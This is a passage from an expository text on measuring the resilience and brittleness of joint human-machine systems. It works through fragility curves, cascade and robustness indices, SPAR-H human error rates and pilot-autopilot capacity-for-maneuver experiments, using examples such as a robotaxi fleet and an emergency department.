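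As far as anyone knows, no patient was harmed. The performance curve for that evening would be flat if it plotted adverse events, but it would show a collapse if it plotted whether staff knew who their patients were. The curve is also harder to interpret because the department's uniform region had moved. Hallway beds had begun several years earlier as an emergency measure and had since become normal practice.

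Turning the plot into a measure would require units on both axes. Demand is easier to quantify, although six critically ill patients make a different demand from sixty patients with sprained ankles. A measure of stretch would have to combine hallway beds, borrowed nurses, double shifts and delayed treatment. The plot also has no rule for locating the boundaries between regions, and nobody can measure the distance to the failure point without knowing where it is. Nemeth and colleagues report that Wreathall and others have tried to select indicators of gaps and gap-filling work. Managers could use such indicators to tell when their staff have entered the extra region, but not how much of it is left.

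A single curve also cannot represent how emergency departments recover from crowding. *Emergency Department Crowding* (Morrison and Wears, 2011) reports that a slow change in a critical variable can suddenly shift a department into a different state, and that a small change back does not restore it. For instance, a department might cope with 30 patients and break down at 31, but not work normally again until the number falls to 22. With 23 to 30 patients, its performance depends on whether it is still recovering from a breakdown. One reason is that patients who wait in the department for a bed tend to stay longer in the hospital, which keeps beds full and prolongs the crowding. Neither the slope of the curve nor the ratio of areas would capture the nine-patient gap between breakdown and recovery.

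### Which part of the curve to measure

Even engineers who accept the analogy disagree about which part of the stress-strain curve matters. *Resilient Engineered Systems*, a 2007 proposal, defines a system's resilience as the energy it can absorb before it reaches its yield stress. *Is toughness a better metaphor than resilience?* argues for toughness instead, because most of a material's capacity to absorb energy and stretch lies in the plastic region, after it yields.

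Ranking materials by resilience, the energy they absorb before yielding, can give the opposite order from ranking them by toughness, the total energy they absorb before breaking. Suppose one bar stretches in proportion to the load, reaches a stress of 10 at a strain of 1, and snaps. It absorbs 5 units of energy, all before yielding. A second bar yields at a stress of 6 and a strain of 0.6, then keeps stretching at the same stress until it breaks at a strain of 5. It absorbs only 1.8 units before yielding but 28.2 in total, so it is less resilient than the first bar but far tougher.

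Another reason to include what happens after the yield point is that people in organizations improvise. If the yield point corresponds to the end of the uniform region, a measure that stops there covers only what an emergency department planned and omits what people improvise, such as hallway beds and borrowed staff.

### Strong or weak, brittle or ductile

Using two numbers avoids some of these arguments. Researchers in naval engineering have borrowed a pair from materials science. The *ultimate stress* is the largest stress a design can withstand, and it separates strong designs from weak ones. The *ultimate strain* is how far a design can deform before it fails, and it separates ductile designs from brittle ones.

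Their example is a simplified ship-layout problem in which designers place one piece of equipment. The model gives every position a score that depends on how much extra cost the designers will tolerate, and lower scores are better. Good positions form valleys in the landscape of scores, such as one in a corner and another at the middle of a wall. Each valley is a class of similar layouts.

A change elsewhere in the ship pushes the equipment, which is like tilting the landscape. At first the best position within the valley shifts a little. If the push exceeds the steepest slope on that side of the valley, no stable position remains there and the design has to jump to another class. That slope is the ultimate stress, and the distance from the bottom of the valley to the ridge is the ultimate strain. A design in a narrow valley with steep sides is therefore strong but brittle, while one in a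 broad, shallow valley is weak but ductile.

The model had up to six classes of layout. Near a cost tolerance of 1.5, all six were possible without any push, but two remained possible only over a narrow range of pushes. The most robust layout had the equipment near the middle of a bulkhead when cost tolerance was low, and at the middle of the opposite wall when it was high. Some layouts were relatively brittle at one cost tolerance and relatively ductile at another, so a designer could not call a layout brittle without specifying the cost tolerance. The design almost never changed gradually from one class to another, but stayed in one class and then switched abruptly.

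These two numbers measure strength and ductility separately, whereas the ratio of *H* to *D* combines them. Designers can also calculate the two numbers before anyone builds the ship. But the model includes no people, and the stress in it is a change in the design specifications, not a storm, a fire or an overworked crew. A layout that designers can easily adjust on the drawing board may still leave the ship without power when a single cable burns through. Ultimate strain measures how far the design can shift before it jumps, but not how much performance is lost in the jump.

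### Curves over time

Infrastructure researchers often score their plots of performance against time by the area under the curve. One version of this score averages over a set *E* of disruptive events:

$$R=\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e\in E}\frac{\int_0^{T}K_e(t)\,dt}{\int_0^{T}K_0(t)\,dt}$$

*K*ₑ is the system's performance when event *e* happens, *K*₀ is its performance when nothing happens, and *T* is the length of the observation period. If there is only one event, the baseline is constant, and performance never rises above it, then *R* is one minus *L*, the average loss that Liu uses for people with an unreliable AI adviser.

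Researchers tried this score on a simulated supply network with 1,000 nodes on four levels. When one top-level node failed, the share of working nodes never fell below 97 percent, and *R* was 0.983. When ten top-level nodes failed and the rest were slow to switch to backup suppliers, the share fell to 40 percent, but *R* was still 0.728. The lowest point and *R* rank these two cases in the same order, but they respond to different remedies. Faster repairs could raise *R* more than additional backup suppliers did, particularly when nodes were slow to switch. Faster repairs don't reduce the initial fall, however, so a company could keep improving its score without becoming less brittle.

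Averaging over events can also hide a weak spot. In a model of the Linux operating system with 36,902 software packages, the average *R* for the failure of one random package was 0.99975, because most packages have few others that depend on them. Attacks on a few important packages, such as a standard library that much other software needs, did far more damage. Unlike standard risk analysis, this version of the score does not weight events by their probability, so it depends heavily on the analyst's choice of *E*.

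The most serious limitation is that a performance curve can accurately record the response to one disturbance without showing that a larger one would cause collapse. In simulations of two networks that depend on each other, destroying somewhere between 15 and 20 percent of the nodes in one network set off a cascade that brought down nearly the whole system. An engineer who tested the system by destroying 10 percent would record only a modest drop in performance.

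*RESMETRIC* (Koenig, Carwehl and Imrie, 2025) describes a software tool that calculates many such scores from the same performance record. The paper points out that a short, deep dip and a long, shallow one can have the same area. The table gives invented figures for two systems over 100 minutes, each at full performance except during its dip.

| | Deep dip | Long dip |
|---|---|---|
| Performance during the dip | 20% | 90% |
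| Length of the dip | 10 minutes | 80 minutes |
| Average performance | 92% | 92% |
| Lowest performance | 20% | 90% |
| Recovery rate (1 ÷ length of dip) | 0.1 | 0.0125 |
| Time below 80% | 10 minutes | 0 minutes |
| Time below 95% | 10 minutes | 80 minutes |

The two systems have the same average performance. The system with the long dip has the higher minimum performance, while the one with the deep dip has the higher recovery rate. Which system does better on time below the threshold changes when the threshold moves from 80 to 95 percent. Combining the scores does not resolve which system is better. The tool's integrated score multiplies several of them, including rapidity, which is the average slope of the recovery divided by the average slope of the fall. A system that takes one minute to fall and one to recover therefore gets the same rapidity as a system that takes an hour for each.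 Koenig and colleagues also warn that rapidity has no upper limit while the other factors cannot exceed one, so multiplying them implicitly weights rapidity.

Analyzing the components of resilience separately is safer. *Measuring Emergency Department Resilience to Demand Surge* (Ouda, Sleptchenko and colleagues, 2023) does this for resistance to a surge and the ability to recover from it, using a simulated emergency department in the United Arab Emirates. The researchers validated the simulation with recorded timestamps.

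Koenig and colleagues' case study shows how much a ranking can change on real data. Four machine learning systems had to identify gases in a pipeline while the sensors slowly degraded. One system was trained once and never updated, and its accuracy stayed below 80 percent throughout. The other three, including one with a lifelong learning loop, stayed above 80 percent until near the end. The researchers then calculated each system's *antifragility*, or how much its resilience improves from one disruption to the next. The system that never updated scored highest, and the lifelong learner scored lowest.

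The score rewards improvement from any starting level. It also depends on what counts as a disruption, because the accuracy record did not mark where each one began. When Koenig and colleagues used another method to find dips, they found only one for the lifelong learner, so they could not calculate its antifragility. The score of the system that never updated almost doubled, and the scores of the other two fell to zero. Koenig and colleagues concluded that such a naive measure, which ranked the least accurate of the four systems highest, may not capture what researchers mean by antifragility.

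None of these scores includes the size of the disruption. *Multidimensional approach to complex system resilience analysis* adds stress to the dimensions of performance and time, displays the result as a heat map, and applies the method to a simulated network. For the robotaxi fleet, each row could represent an outage of a certain size, each column a minute since the outage began, and each color the share of requests that helpers answer promptly. If the fleet were brittle, two neighboring rows would have very different colors, and a slow recovery would appear as a long streak within a row.

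A map like this needs at least one disruption for every row, and preferably several, because two outages of the same size rarely unfold the same way. A simulation can supply thousands of disruptions, but a hospital has only a few to learn from, and its staff change how they work after each one. Where the records show only whether a system failed, and not how well it performed, engineers can instead use a fragility curve, which plots the probability of failure against the intensity of the stress.

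## Measures from reliability and risk analysis

Earthquake engineers seldom have a record of how a building's performance declined as the shaking grew. They can see afterwards whether it collapsed, and they can simulate the shaking that would bring it down. Baker (2015), in *Efficient analytical fragility function fitting using dynamic structural analysis*, gives the usual formula for a fragility curve:

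$$P(\text{fail}\mid s)=\Phi\left(\frac{\ln(s/\theta)}{\beta}\right)$$

Here *s* is the intensity of the stress, and *P*(fail | *s*) is the probability of failure at that intensity. The median, *θ*, is the intensity at which the system has an even chance of failing. *β* is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of the intensity at which failure occurs, so a smaller *β* gives a steeper curve. Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, which turns a number of standard deviations into a probability. For example, Φ(0) is 0.5 and Φ(1) is about 0.84.

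Suppose the robotaxi company counts its fleet as failed when helpers answer fewer than half of all requests within three minutes. If *θ* is 60 affected cars and *β* is 0.3, an outage affecting 45 cars has a 17 percent chance of causing a failure, and one affecting 80 cars has an 83 percent chance.

To estimate *θ* and *β*, engineers can scale up each of several recorded earthquakes in a simulation until the building collapses, and note the intensity at which it does. The mean of the logarithms of these intensities is ln *θ*, and their standard deviation is *β*. The company could do the same with simulated outages in three parts of the city. If the fleet fails at 40, 60 and 90 affected cars, *θ* is 60 and *β* is about 0.41.

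Baker questions whether a moderate earthquake, scaled up, resembles a real extreme one. The alternative is to choose separate earthquakes for each intensity, count the collapses, and find the curve that makes those counts most probable. This maximum likelihood method requires only a record of whether each trial ended in failure, and it works even if no two trials had the same intensity. A hospital could therefore fit a curve to its incident log, although estimating a small failure probability takes a great many trials.

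Ordinary least squares is the wrong way to fit this curve because it gives a gap of ten percentage points the same weight everywhere. If none of 20 simulated earthquakes caused a collapse at some intensity, a fitted probability of 10 percent is a poor match, since 20 trials would then produce at least one collapse 88 percent of the time. At an intensity where half caused a collapse, a fitted probability of 60 percent is quite plausible. In Baker's example, least squares gave collapse probabilities that were too high at low intensities.

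### Why a steep curve need not mean an abrupt collapse

The steepness, *β*, describes how much the point of failure varies from case to case, not how fast performance falls in any one case. This limits the formula as a measure of brittleness, although it does separate *β*, which has no units, from the distance to the boundary, *θ*.

Two more invented fleets show the difference. The sudden fleet gives full service up to a threshold number of affected cars and none beyond it. The threshold is 40, 60 or 90 cars, depending on which part of the city has the outage. The gradual fleet loses one percentage point of service for every affected car, wherever the outage is. Its owner counts service of 40 percent or less as failure.

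| | Sudden fleet | Gradual fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Fails at | 40, 60 or 90 cars | always 60 cars |
| *θ* | 60 | 60 |
| *β* | 0.41 | 0 |
| Shape of fragility curve | gentle slope | vertical step |
| Service lost to one more car at the point of failure | 100 points | 1 point |

Using *β* as a measure of brittleness would reverse the correct ranking of these fleets. Reducing a performance record to a binary outcome discards how performance declined, so two systems with very different declines can have the same fragility curve.

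*β* also grows with the analyst's ignorance. The documentation for an earthquake-modeling toolkit from GEM, the Global Earthquake Model Foundation, combines three sources of uncertainty:

$$\beta=\sqrt{\beta_1^2+\beta_2^2+\beta_3^2}$$

Here *β*₁ stands for differences between earthquake records, *β*₂ for differences between buildings of the same type, and *β*₃ for uncertainty about where each damage state begins. With values of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the total is 0.58. An engineer who studies one particular building instead of its whole type can drop *β*₂, which lowers the total to 0.5 and makes the curve steeper without any change to the building.

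*Formulating, Fitting and Fusing Fragility Functions (F5)* (Hariri Ardebili and Sattar, 2026) compared sources of uncertainty for a reinforced concrete bridge column. Uncertainty about the model changed the fragility estimates substantially more than random variation in the materials did, especially for severe damage. Their *Unification of Multi-Source and Multi-Fidelity Fragility Functions* (2026) tried several ways of merging different fragility curves into one and found that the results varied a great deal with the data, the assumptions and the fidelity of the models. Models of concrete columns are far more mature than models of a control room on a night shift, so a *β* for a joint system would deserve even less trust.

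An insurer can still estimate the yearly chance of collapse by combining a fragility curve with how often each intensity occurs, and for that purpose *β* should include uncertainty from lack of knowledge. The economists Margalef, Mayoral and colleagues define fragility as the ease with which something fails, and they sort its measures into five types. Three correspond to quantities here: the critical stress (*θ*), the conditional probability (a point on the curve) and the unconditional probability (the yearly chance). The other two are failure conditions and composite indices, so the list does not include abruptness.

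### How load sharing turns one failure into many

A fragility curve describes a system as a single object, but many collapses spread from part to part. Suppose four rods with strengths of 1, 2, 3 and 4 hold up a platform and share its weight equally.

If the rods yield, each one stretches when its load reaches its strength but keeps carrying that load. At a total load of 4, every rod carries 1 and the weakest yields. It still carries 1 while the other three share the rest, so the next rod yields at a total load of 7 and the one after that at 9. The platform sags visibly each of these three times before the strongest rod yields at 10, which is the sum of the four strengths and the most the platform can bear.

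If the rods snap, the weakest again goes at a load of 4, but now it carries nothing afterwards. The other three hold until the load reaches 6, and then they all fail in one cascade:

| Rods intact | Load on each at a total of 6 | Strength of the weakest | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 | 1 | has already snapped at a load of 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | snaps |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | snaps |
| 1 | 6 | 4 | snaps |

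A group of surviving rods can carry a load equal to the number of rods in the group times the strength of its weakest member. The capacity is the largest of these loads. Here the loads are 4 × 1, 3 × 2, 2 × 3 and 1 × 4, so the capacity is 6. A load of 6 divided equally among the four rods is 1.5 each, which is too much for only one of them. An analyst who forgot that a broken rod's load shifts to the surviving rods would therefore expect the other three to survive.

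If the rods are the kind that snap, making them more alike through better quality control raises their capacity but removes the warning that early breakages give. Four rods of strength 2.5 have the same total strength as before, but they bear a load of up to 10, two thirds more than the less uniform set, and then all break at once.

People often decide whether a part yields or snaps. Suppose four hospitals share a city's ambulance patients. A full hospital can yield by treating as many patients as it has room for and sending only the excess elsewhere, or snap by closing to ambulances and sending its whole share to the other hospitals. If the hospitals have the same relative capacities as the rods, the city can cope with 10 units of demand under the first policy and 6 under the second. The capacities are the same in both cases, so listing them would not show the difference.

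### Cliff edges in nuclear safety

In the platform of snapping rods, a load of 5.9 breaks one rod, while a load of 6 breaks them all. Nuclear engineers call a jump like this a cliff edge effect. The 2022 edition of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) safety and security glossary defines it as severely abnormal conditions that arise when a facility passes abruptly from one status to another after "a small deviation in a parameter or a small variation in an input value."

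Flooding is the clearest case. If a six-meter wall protects a plant's emergency generators, a 5.9-meter flood won't reach them, but a 6.1-meter flood can disable them all at once. The 2011 tsunami at Fukushima Daiichi rose above the reactors' ground level and flooded generators and electrical panels that were supposed to back one another up.

The IAEA definition comes closer to brittleness than a fragility curve does, because it compares a small change in an input with the size of the resulting change in the plant. But it only identifies instances and provides no scale for measuring them, nor does it specify how small the deviation or how severe the abnormality must be. An engineer who supplied those figures would still face the problems of scale that affect any slope, and would need to know which parameter to vary.

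Whether a system has a cliff edge works well as a checklist question. Engineers analyze an earthquake or flood somewhat worse than the one the design assumes and look for a sudden change in the outcome. They can then move the edge further away with a higher wall, or make crossing it less disastrous with waterproof generator rooms or portable pumps that a crew can connect after the water arrives. The pumps may not help if the crew has never practiced with them.

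### The robustness index

Jack Baker, with Matthias Schubert and Michael Faber, proposed a number for how far damage spreads in *On the assessment of robustness* (2008). They split risk, meaning the probability of each outcome times its cost, into a direct part from the initial damage and an indirect part from whatever follows. The index is

$$I_{\text{rob}}=\frac{R_{\text{dir}}}{R_{\text{dir}}+R_{\text{ind}}}$$

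It is 1 if damage never spreads and approaches 0 if nearly all the risk comes from its spreading.

Suppose a rod costs $10,000 to replace and a fallen platform costs another $1 million. Each year there is a 10 percent chance that the load peaks at 5 and a 1 percent chance that it peaks at 6. Otherwise it stays below 4. The weakest rod fails at either peak, so the direct risk is 0.11 × $10,000, or $1,100 a year. If the rods snap, the peak of 6 also destroys the other three and the platform, which adds an indirect risk of 0.01 × $1,030,000, or $10,300 a year, and the index is 0.10. If the rods yield instead and the owner replaces the stretched one, there is no indirect risk and the index is 1.

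So far this agrees with intuition, and unlike *β* the index depends on what happens after the first part fails. But because the index is a ratio, it can improve just because the direct risk has grown. If the rods cost $100,000 each, the direct risk rises to $11,000 and the indirect risk to $13,000, and the index rises from 0.10 to 0.46, even though the platform collapses just as often and in the same way. Baker, Schubert and Faber accepted that a system with a very large direct risk could score well, and wanted designers to rule such systems out on other grounds first.

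The index also covers only the loads on the analyst's list. The four equal rods of strength 2.5 suffer no damage at loads of 5 or 6, so both risks are zero and the index is undefined, although a load of 10 would bring the platform down without warning. The analyst also has to decide where direct damage stops. For the robotaxi fleet, cars that wait at dark signals are presumably direct damage and an ambulance stuck behind them is indirect, but a car that blocks another car could be counted as either.

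### Brittle states

*Measures of Tipping Points, Robustness, and Path Dependence* (Bramson, 2008) defines brittleness by whether a system can return to a given state. It represents the system as a Markov model, a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving from each one to the others. A state's resilience is the probability that the system, having started there, will return to it. Its fragility is one minus its resilience. A state is *brittle* if its fragility is one, meaning that the system never returns to it.

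A small model of the fleet has three states and moves in steps of ten minutes:

| From | To normal | To backlog | To gridlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Backlog | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Gridlock | 0 | 0 | 1 |

From the normal state, the fleet can stay there (probability 0.9) or enter a backlog and recover (0.1 × 0.8), so the normal state has a resilience of 0.98 and a fragility of 0.02. The backlog state has a resilience of 0.8, because the fleet recovers with probability 0.8 and will then eventually have another backlog.

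Bramson's formula needs a correction to give these answers. As written, it adds up the probability of being in the state after one step, two steps and so on:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}P(s_t=S_i\mid s_0=S_i)$$

For the normal state, the first two terms are 0.9 and 0.89. They add up to 1.79, which is too large to be a probability, because the sum counts repeated visits. Bramson intends the sum to be a probability, which requires each term to be the probability of a *first* return.

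Even with that correction, the definition has little to do with collapse. Gridlock has a fragility of zero, because a fleet that can never leave a state is always in it. No state in the table is brittle, because some path leads from each state back to itself, even though there is a real chance of permanent gridlock. If the fleet could not recover from a backlog, the backlog would be brittle, which is a reasonable name for a point of no return. But an expendable rocket on its launch pad is also in a brittle state, even if its mission goes perfectly.

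The answer also depends on how finely the modeler divides the states. An airliner might return many times to the state "cruising on autopilot." But if the model also records the fuel on board, the airliner never returns to any in-flight state, so all of those states are brittle.

Bramson's related idea of recoverability is more promising for joint systems because it describes the human and the machine together. In an aircraft example, the modeler collects all the configurations that the autopilot can manage into one set. Wind, passengers, the pilot and the autopilot itself can all move the aircraft out of the set, and the recoverability of each exit is the probability that the aircraft gets back in. Engineers could use this to rank failures by seriousness. Losing an airspeed sensor at high altitude might have a recoverability of 0.99, and losing it near the ground in a storm, 0.7. The numbers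 don't measure how much warning the pilot gets, and a tired pilot has to be a separate state from a rested one, because the model's only memory is its current state.

### Multiplying human error rates

Someone still has to supply the 0.7. Estimating how likely people are to carry out a task correctly is the business of human reliability analysis, a field that grew up around nuclear power. One widely used method is SPAR-H, whose manual Gertman and colleagues wrote for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in 2005. It starts from a base error probability of 0.01 for diagnosing a problem and 0.001 for taking an action. The analyst then rates eight conditions and multiplies. These are some of the factors for diagnosis:

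| Condition | Multipliers |
|---|---|
| Available time | extra 0.1; barely adequate 10; inadequate: certain failure |
| Stress | high 2; extreme 5 |
| Complexity | moderate 2; high 5 |
| Experience and training | high 0.5; low 10 |
| Procedures | poor 5; incomplete 20; not available 50 |
| Displays and controls | good 0.5; poor 10; missing or misleading 50 |

Extreme stress, high complexity and incomplete procedures together multiply the base rate by 500, which would give a diagnosis error probability of 5. To avoid such results, SPAR-H applies a correction when three or more conditions are worse than normal. If *p* is the base rate and *M* the product of the multipliers, then

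$$P(\text{error})=\frac{pM}{p(M-1)+1}$$

and the 5 becomes 0.83.

The multipliers look more exact than they are. The manual does not explain clearly where they came from, so *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers* (Boring and Blackman, 2007) reconstructs their history. It traces many to THERP, an older method, and others to expert judgment.

It is unclear whether analysts should multiply the factors. A newer NRC method, IDHEAS-ECA, adds most of the increases instead. For factors of 5, 2 and 10, multiplying gives 100, while adding the increases of 4, 1 and 9 to a baseline of 1 gives 15. The choice determines how steeply the predicted error rate rises when several things go wrong together, which is when a brittle system would collapse. The NRC funded Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) to evaluate the technical basis for IDHEAS-ECA's mostly additive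 form.

### Can the method represent a rescue?

It can represent a rescue that the analyst has thought of. Suppose the platform's rods tear slowly enough for a supervisor to unload it after the first one breaks. With barely adequate time (×10) and extreme stress (×5), the supervisor has a 0.5 chance of misjudging the situation and a 0.05 chance of making an error in the unloading. SPAR-H adds the two, so the rescue fails 55 percent of the time. The chance of rescue lowers the platform's indirect risk from $10,300 to $5,665 and raises its robustness index from 0.10 to 0.16. An analyst could usefully compare this improvement with the effect of training the supervisor or installing a better alarm.

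SPAR-H also accounts for one failure making the next more likely. If a crew has a 10 percent chance of missing a problem and the same crew checks again soon afterwards, an analyst might assign "high dependence," which gives the second check a failure probability of (1 + 0.1)/2, or 55 percent. The chance that both fail is then 5.5 percent, compared with 1 percent if the checks were independent. This rule is for successive human tasks, so it does not directly cover cases where a computer's early recommendation shapes a pilot's judgment, as happened in Layton and colleagues' experiment. The closest substitute is to rate the display as misleading, which raises the chance of a wrong diagnosis to 50 percent.

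Overload is harder to model. The rating for available time gives a crude curve for diagnosis errors, with rates of 1 percent when time is normal, 10 percent when it is barely adequate and 100 percent when it is inadequate. The sharp jumps come from the method's categories, so an analyst who revises an estimate of the available time by a few seconds can multiply a task's error rate by ten. The method also rates one task at a time. In the ten-helper fleet, each request that takes too long shortens the time left for all the others, so the analyst would need a model of the queue before choosing any rating.

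Improvised rescues get the worst ratings because they have no procedure by definition, and "not available" carries a multiplier of 50. With the supervisor's time pressure and stress included, the calculated probability that the diagnosis alone fails is 96 percent after the correction. An analyst who relied on these multipliers would have expected the emergency staff described by Nemeth and colleagues to fail, yet the staff improvised during an evening surge and regained control within hours. One case does not establish a success rate, and people talk about rescues more readily than about improvisations that made things worse.

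A deeper difficulty is that the method estimates how often people will fail at tasks listed in advance, so the best possible result is an error rate of zero. If a nurse invents a new way to sort patients, the calculation leaves out that success because it doesn't correspond to a listed task. A system whose safety depends on such inventions will therefore look more brittle than it is.

### Is avoiding failure enough?

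Paglioni, Troxell and colleagues argue in *Developing a Quantitative Resiliency Approach* (2026) that avoiding failure is too narrow a basis for decisions about complex systems, because reliability calculations don't cover what happens after a system fails. They want engineers to weigh both how well a system avoids failure and how it responds when it fails, a combination they call resiliency.

Suppose one water utility loses service once every ten years on average and takes 30 days to restore it, while another loses service once a month on average for five minutes. If the failures are random, the first utility has a 90 percent chance of getting through a year without a failure, and the second has about a six in a million chance. But over a decade, customers of the first can expect to spend 30 days without water, and customers of the second only ten hours.

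Paglioni and colleagues argue that engineers who design for maximum reliability may produce a brittle system, one tuned closely to normal operation and lacking the spare capacity and alternative routes that would help in an event nobody modeled. They also acknowledge that a system that can reconfigure itself has more interacting parts, which can make it less reliable from day to day. They cite the worldwide computer outages of 2024, which began with a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike, as a sign of how far faults now spread between connected systems.

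They overstate the case when they say that risk analysis does not consider how a system responds to failure. Indirect risk in the robustness index measures that response, and SPAR-H exists partly to assign probabilities to recovery actions. One of their equations, which makes reliability proportional to one minus total risk, is also shaky. Risk here is probability times consequence, so the equation works if every failure has a consequence of one. If consequences are measured in dollars or deaths, risk is too, and it cannot be subtracted from one.

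The criticism is stronger when applied to how companies and regulators make decisions. A required failure rate is easy to write into a contract, but it gives the supplier no reason to care what happens when the system fails. Paglioni and colleagues propose starting from models of repairable systems, which follow a system through failure and restoration instead of stopping at the first breakdown. The simplest of these models use a constant repair rate. But two technicians who can each fix a pump in an hour can keep up with one breakdown an hour, not five, and a crew that has worked through the night makes repairs more slowly. For a joint system, the repair rate has to depend on how much of the crew is still free.

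## Measures of remaining capacity to respond

Woods's operational definition of brittleness also starts from how much of the crew is still free. A system's *capacity for maneuver* is the response capacity it still has free, and a system with none left is saturated. The risk of saturation depends on how this capacity compares with what ongoing and upcoming events will require. Woods defines brittleness as "insufficient graceful extensibility to manage the risk of saturation."

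Suppose five of the robotaxi company's ten helpers are busy. The other five are plenty if a concert is about to end and add two requests a minute, but too few if a power cut adds eight. If the company can call in ten more helpers within minutes, even the power cut causes only a short backlog. Woods gives no formula, but an engineer could write the risk of saturation as

$$P(D>R+E)$$

where *R* is the capacity still free, *E* is the capacity the system can add in time, and *D* is the extra demand. If there is a 5 percent chance on any day that demand will rise by more than five requests a minute, and a 1 percent chance that it will rise by more than fifteen, the ten on-call helpers reduce the daily risk from 5 percent to 1 percent.

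Engineers have made the most progress with *R*, which a supervisor can find by counting idle helpers. *D* requires a forecast, and Woods stresses that events at the boundary fall outside the model behind the plans and are not just rare events with a known frequency. *E* is uncertain too, because a company that has never called in its off-duty staff at short notice can only guess how many will come.

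### Why normal output can be misleading

Suppose ice builds up on one wing of an airplane and pulls that wing down. The autopilot moves the control surfaces to counter the pull, using another tenth of their range each minute. For nine minutes the wings stay level and the airplane holds its course. In the tenth minute the controls reach their limit, and soon afterwards the airplane starts to roll. If the autopilot then disconnects, the pilot takes over an airplane that is already out of control and has no control range left to counter the roll.

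Resilience engineers borrow the term *decompensation* from medicine. A decompensating system compensates for a growing disturbance until it exhausts its capacity to respond, and then its performance collapses. Woods describes the danger as responses too slow and stale to keep pace with events.

Measures of output can miss a controller's shrinking capacity to respond because the controller cancels the disturbances that would change the output. The steadier it holds the output, the less the output shows how hard it is working. In the example, the bank angle is zero in both the first and ninth minutes, while the unused control range shrinks from 90 percent to 10 percent. People who compensate for a problem hide it in the same way, as the staff of the crowded emergency department did.

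Reserve does not fully indicate brittleness either. Woods lists two other ways in which adaptation breaks down, and idle staff do not prevent them. Groups can work at cross-purposes, each meeting its own goals while making another group's job harder, as when a car waits in an intersection for permission to proceed as a precaution and blocks an ambulance behind it. An organization can also keep using an approach that no longer fits the situation.

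### A formula for capacity for maneuver

Eraslan, Yildiz and Annaswamy (2020), in *Shared Control Between Pilots and Autopilots*, apply the idea to aircraft. An actuator is a device that moves a control surface, such as the elevator on the tail. If *u*ᵢ(*t*) is the input to actuator *i* at time *t* and *u*ₘₐₓ,ᵢ is its limit, the unused fraction is

$$c_i(t)=1-\frac{|u_i(t)|}{u_{\max,i}}$$

The designers also choose a buffer *δ*, the fraction of the range that they would like to keep free. With every limit scaled to one, the capacity for maneuver is

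$$\text{CfM}=\frac{\operatorname{rms}\left(\min_i c_i(t)\right)}{\delta}$$

The minimum at each moment is the value for the actuator closest to its limit. The root mean square (rms) is calculated by squaring these values, averaging them from the failure to the end of the flight, and taking the square root.

An actuator that stays at 75 percent of its limit has an unused fraction of 0.25. If the buffer is also 25 percent, the score is 0.25 ÷ 0.25, or 1, which means the aircraft has exactly the reserve its designers wanted. At 95 percent of the limit, the score falls to 0.05 ÷ 0.25, or 0.2. An idle actuator scores 4, and one that stays at its limit scores 0.

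This score, unlike a count of crashes, can change well before anything goes wrong, but averaging over the flight can hide saturation. An actuator that is idle half the time and at its limit the other half has a root mean square of about 0.71 and scores 2.8. That is almost three times the score of an actuator that stays safely at 75 percent. The lowest reserve during the flight, or the time spent in the buffer, would be a better warning.

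Eraslan and colleagues' printed formula also has a scaling problem. It divides by *δ* times the actuator's limit, which gives the results above only if the limit is one, but the elevator's limit in their experiments was three.

### Giving up performance to keep a reserve

A pilot with a damaged airplane can preserve some control range by flying less ambitiously, for example by climbing more slowly. Eraslan and colleagues call this *graceful command degradation* and measure it as

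$$\text{GCD}=\frac{\operatorname{rms}\left(x_m(t)-r_0(t)\right)}{\operatorname{rms}\left(r_0(t)\right)}$$

Here *r*₀ is the original command and *x*ₘ is the response the autopilot now aims for. If the command is to climb at ten meters a second and the autopilot lowers its target to eight, the degradation is 0.2.

A setting called *μ* controls the trade-off. While the input that the autopilot wants, *u*ₐ, is outside the buffer, *μ* has no effect. Once a positive *u*ₐ enters the buffer, the autopilot replaces it, again with the limit scaled to one, with

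$$u=\frac{u_a+\mu(1-\delta)}{1+\mu}$$

Suppose the autopilot commands 95 percent of the range and the buffer is 25 percent. With *μ* at zero, it uses 95 percent and the capacity score is 0.2. With *μ* at one, it uses 85 percent and the score is 0.6. With *μ* at three, it uses 80 percent and the score is 0.8. The airplane follows the original command less closely as *μ* rises. Eraslan and colleagues leave the choice of *μ* to the pilot, who is more likely to know whether a slower climb is acceptable.

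Reporting both the capacity score and the degradation score makes the measure harder to game. An airplane could earn a high capacity score by barely responding to commands, but its degradation score would be poor.

### When should a pilot take over?

Eraslan and colleagues ran two experiments on how pilots and autopilots could use this information. The first tested when an alert should prompt a person to take over. Fifteen people, one of them a pilot, used a desktop simulator in which the task was to keep a dot, representing the aircraft's nose, inside a moving circle. An autopilot did this until a simulated failure made the aircraft respond more sluggishly and added a 0.2-second delay. A sound then signaled the participant to take over with a joystick.

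The alert sounded at one of three times: immediately, after 5.5 seconds, or at a moment calculated from the remaining capacity. In the third case, the computer sounded the alert when the remaining capacity was changing at an unusual rate, roughly three standard deviations from the average. For this failure, that took 1.1 seconds. The table compares the results with a simulation in which the autopilot kept control throughout.

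| | Autopilot alone | Late alert | Immediate alert | Alert based on reserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay before alert | no alert | 5.5 s | 0 s | 1.1 s |
| Tracking error | 478 | 383 | 354 | 348 |
| Capacity score | 8.92 | 6.84 | 6.80 | 7.06 |
| Rise in error around the failure | not reported | 216 | 82 | 26 |

The last row is the error in the ten seconds after the failure minus the error in the ten seconds before it, so a low figure means a smooth handover. By this measure the alert based on reserve did much better than the others. Its advantage in overall tracking error was small. The standard errors were 14 to 16, so its six-point gap from the immediate alert is negligible, and even the 35-point gap from the late alert is not conclusive.

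The capacity scores are useful only for comparing conditions, because all of them exceed the maximum that the formula allows. The autopilot working alone kept the most capacity but tracked the circle worst. Eraslan and colleagues explain that it did not use the actuators effectively against the failure. A large reserve can therefore mean that a system is using too little of its capacity. Similarly, a control room full of idle helpers may mean that the cars' requests are not getting through.

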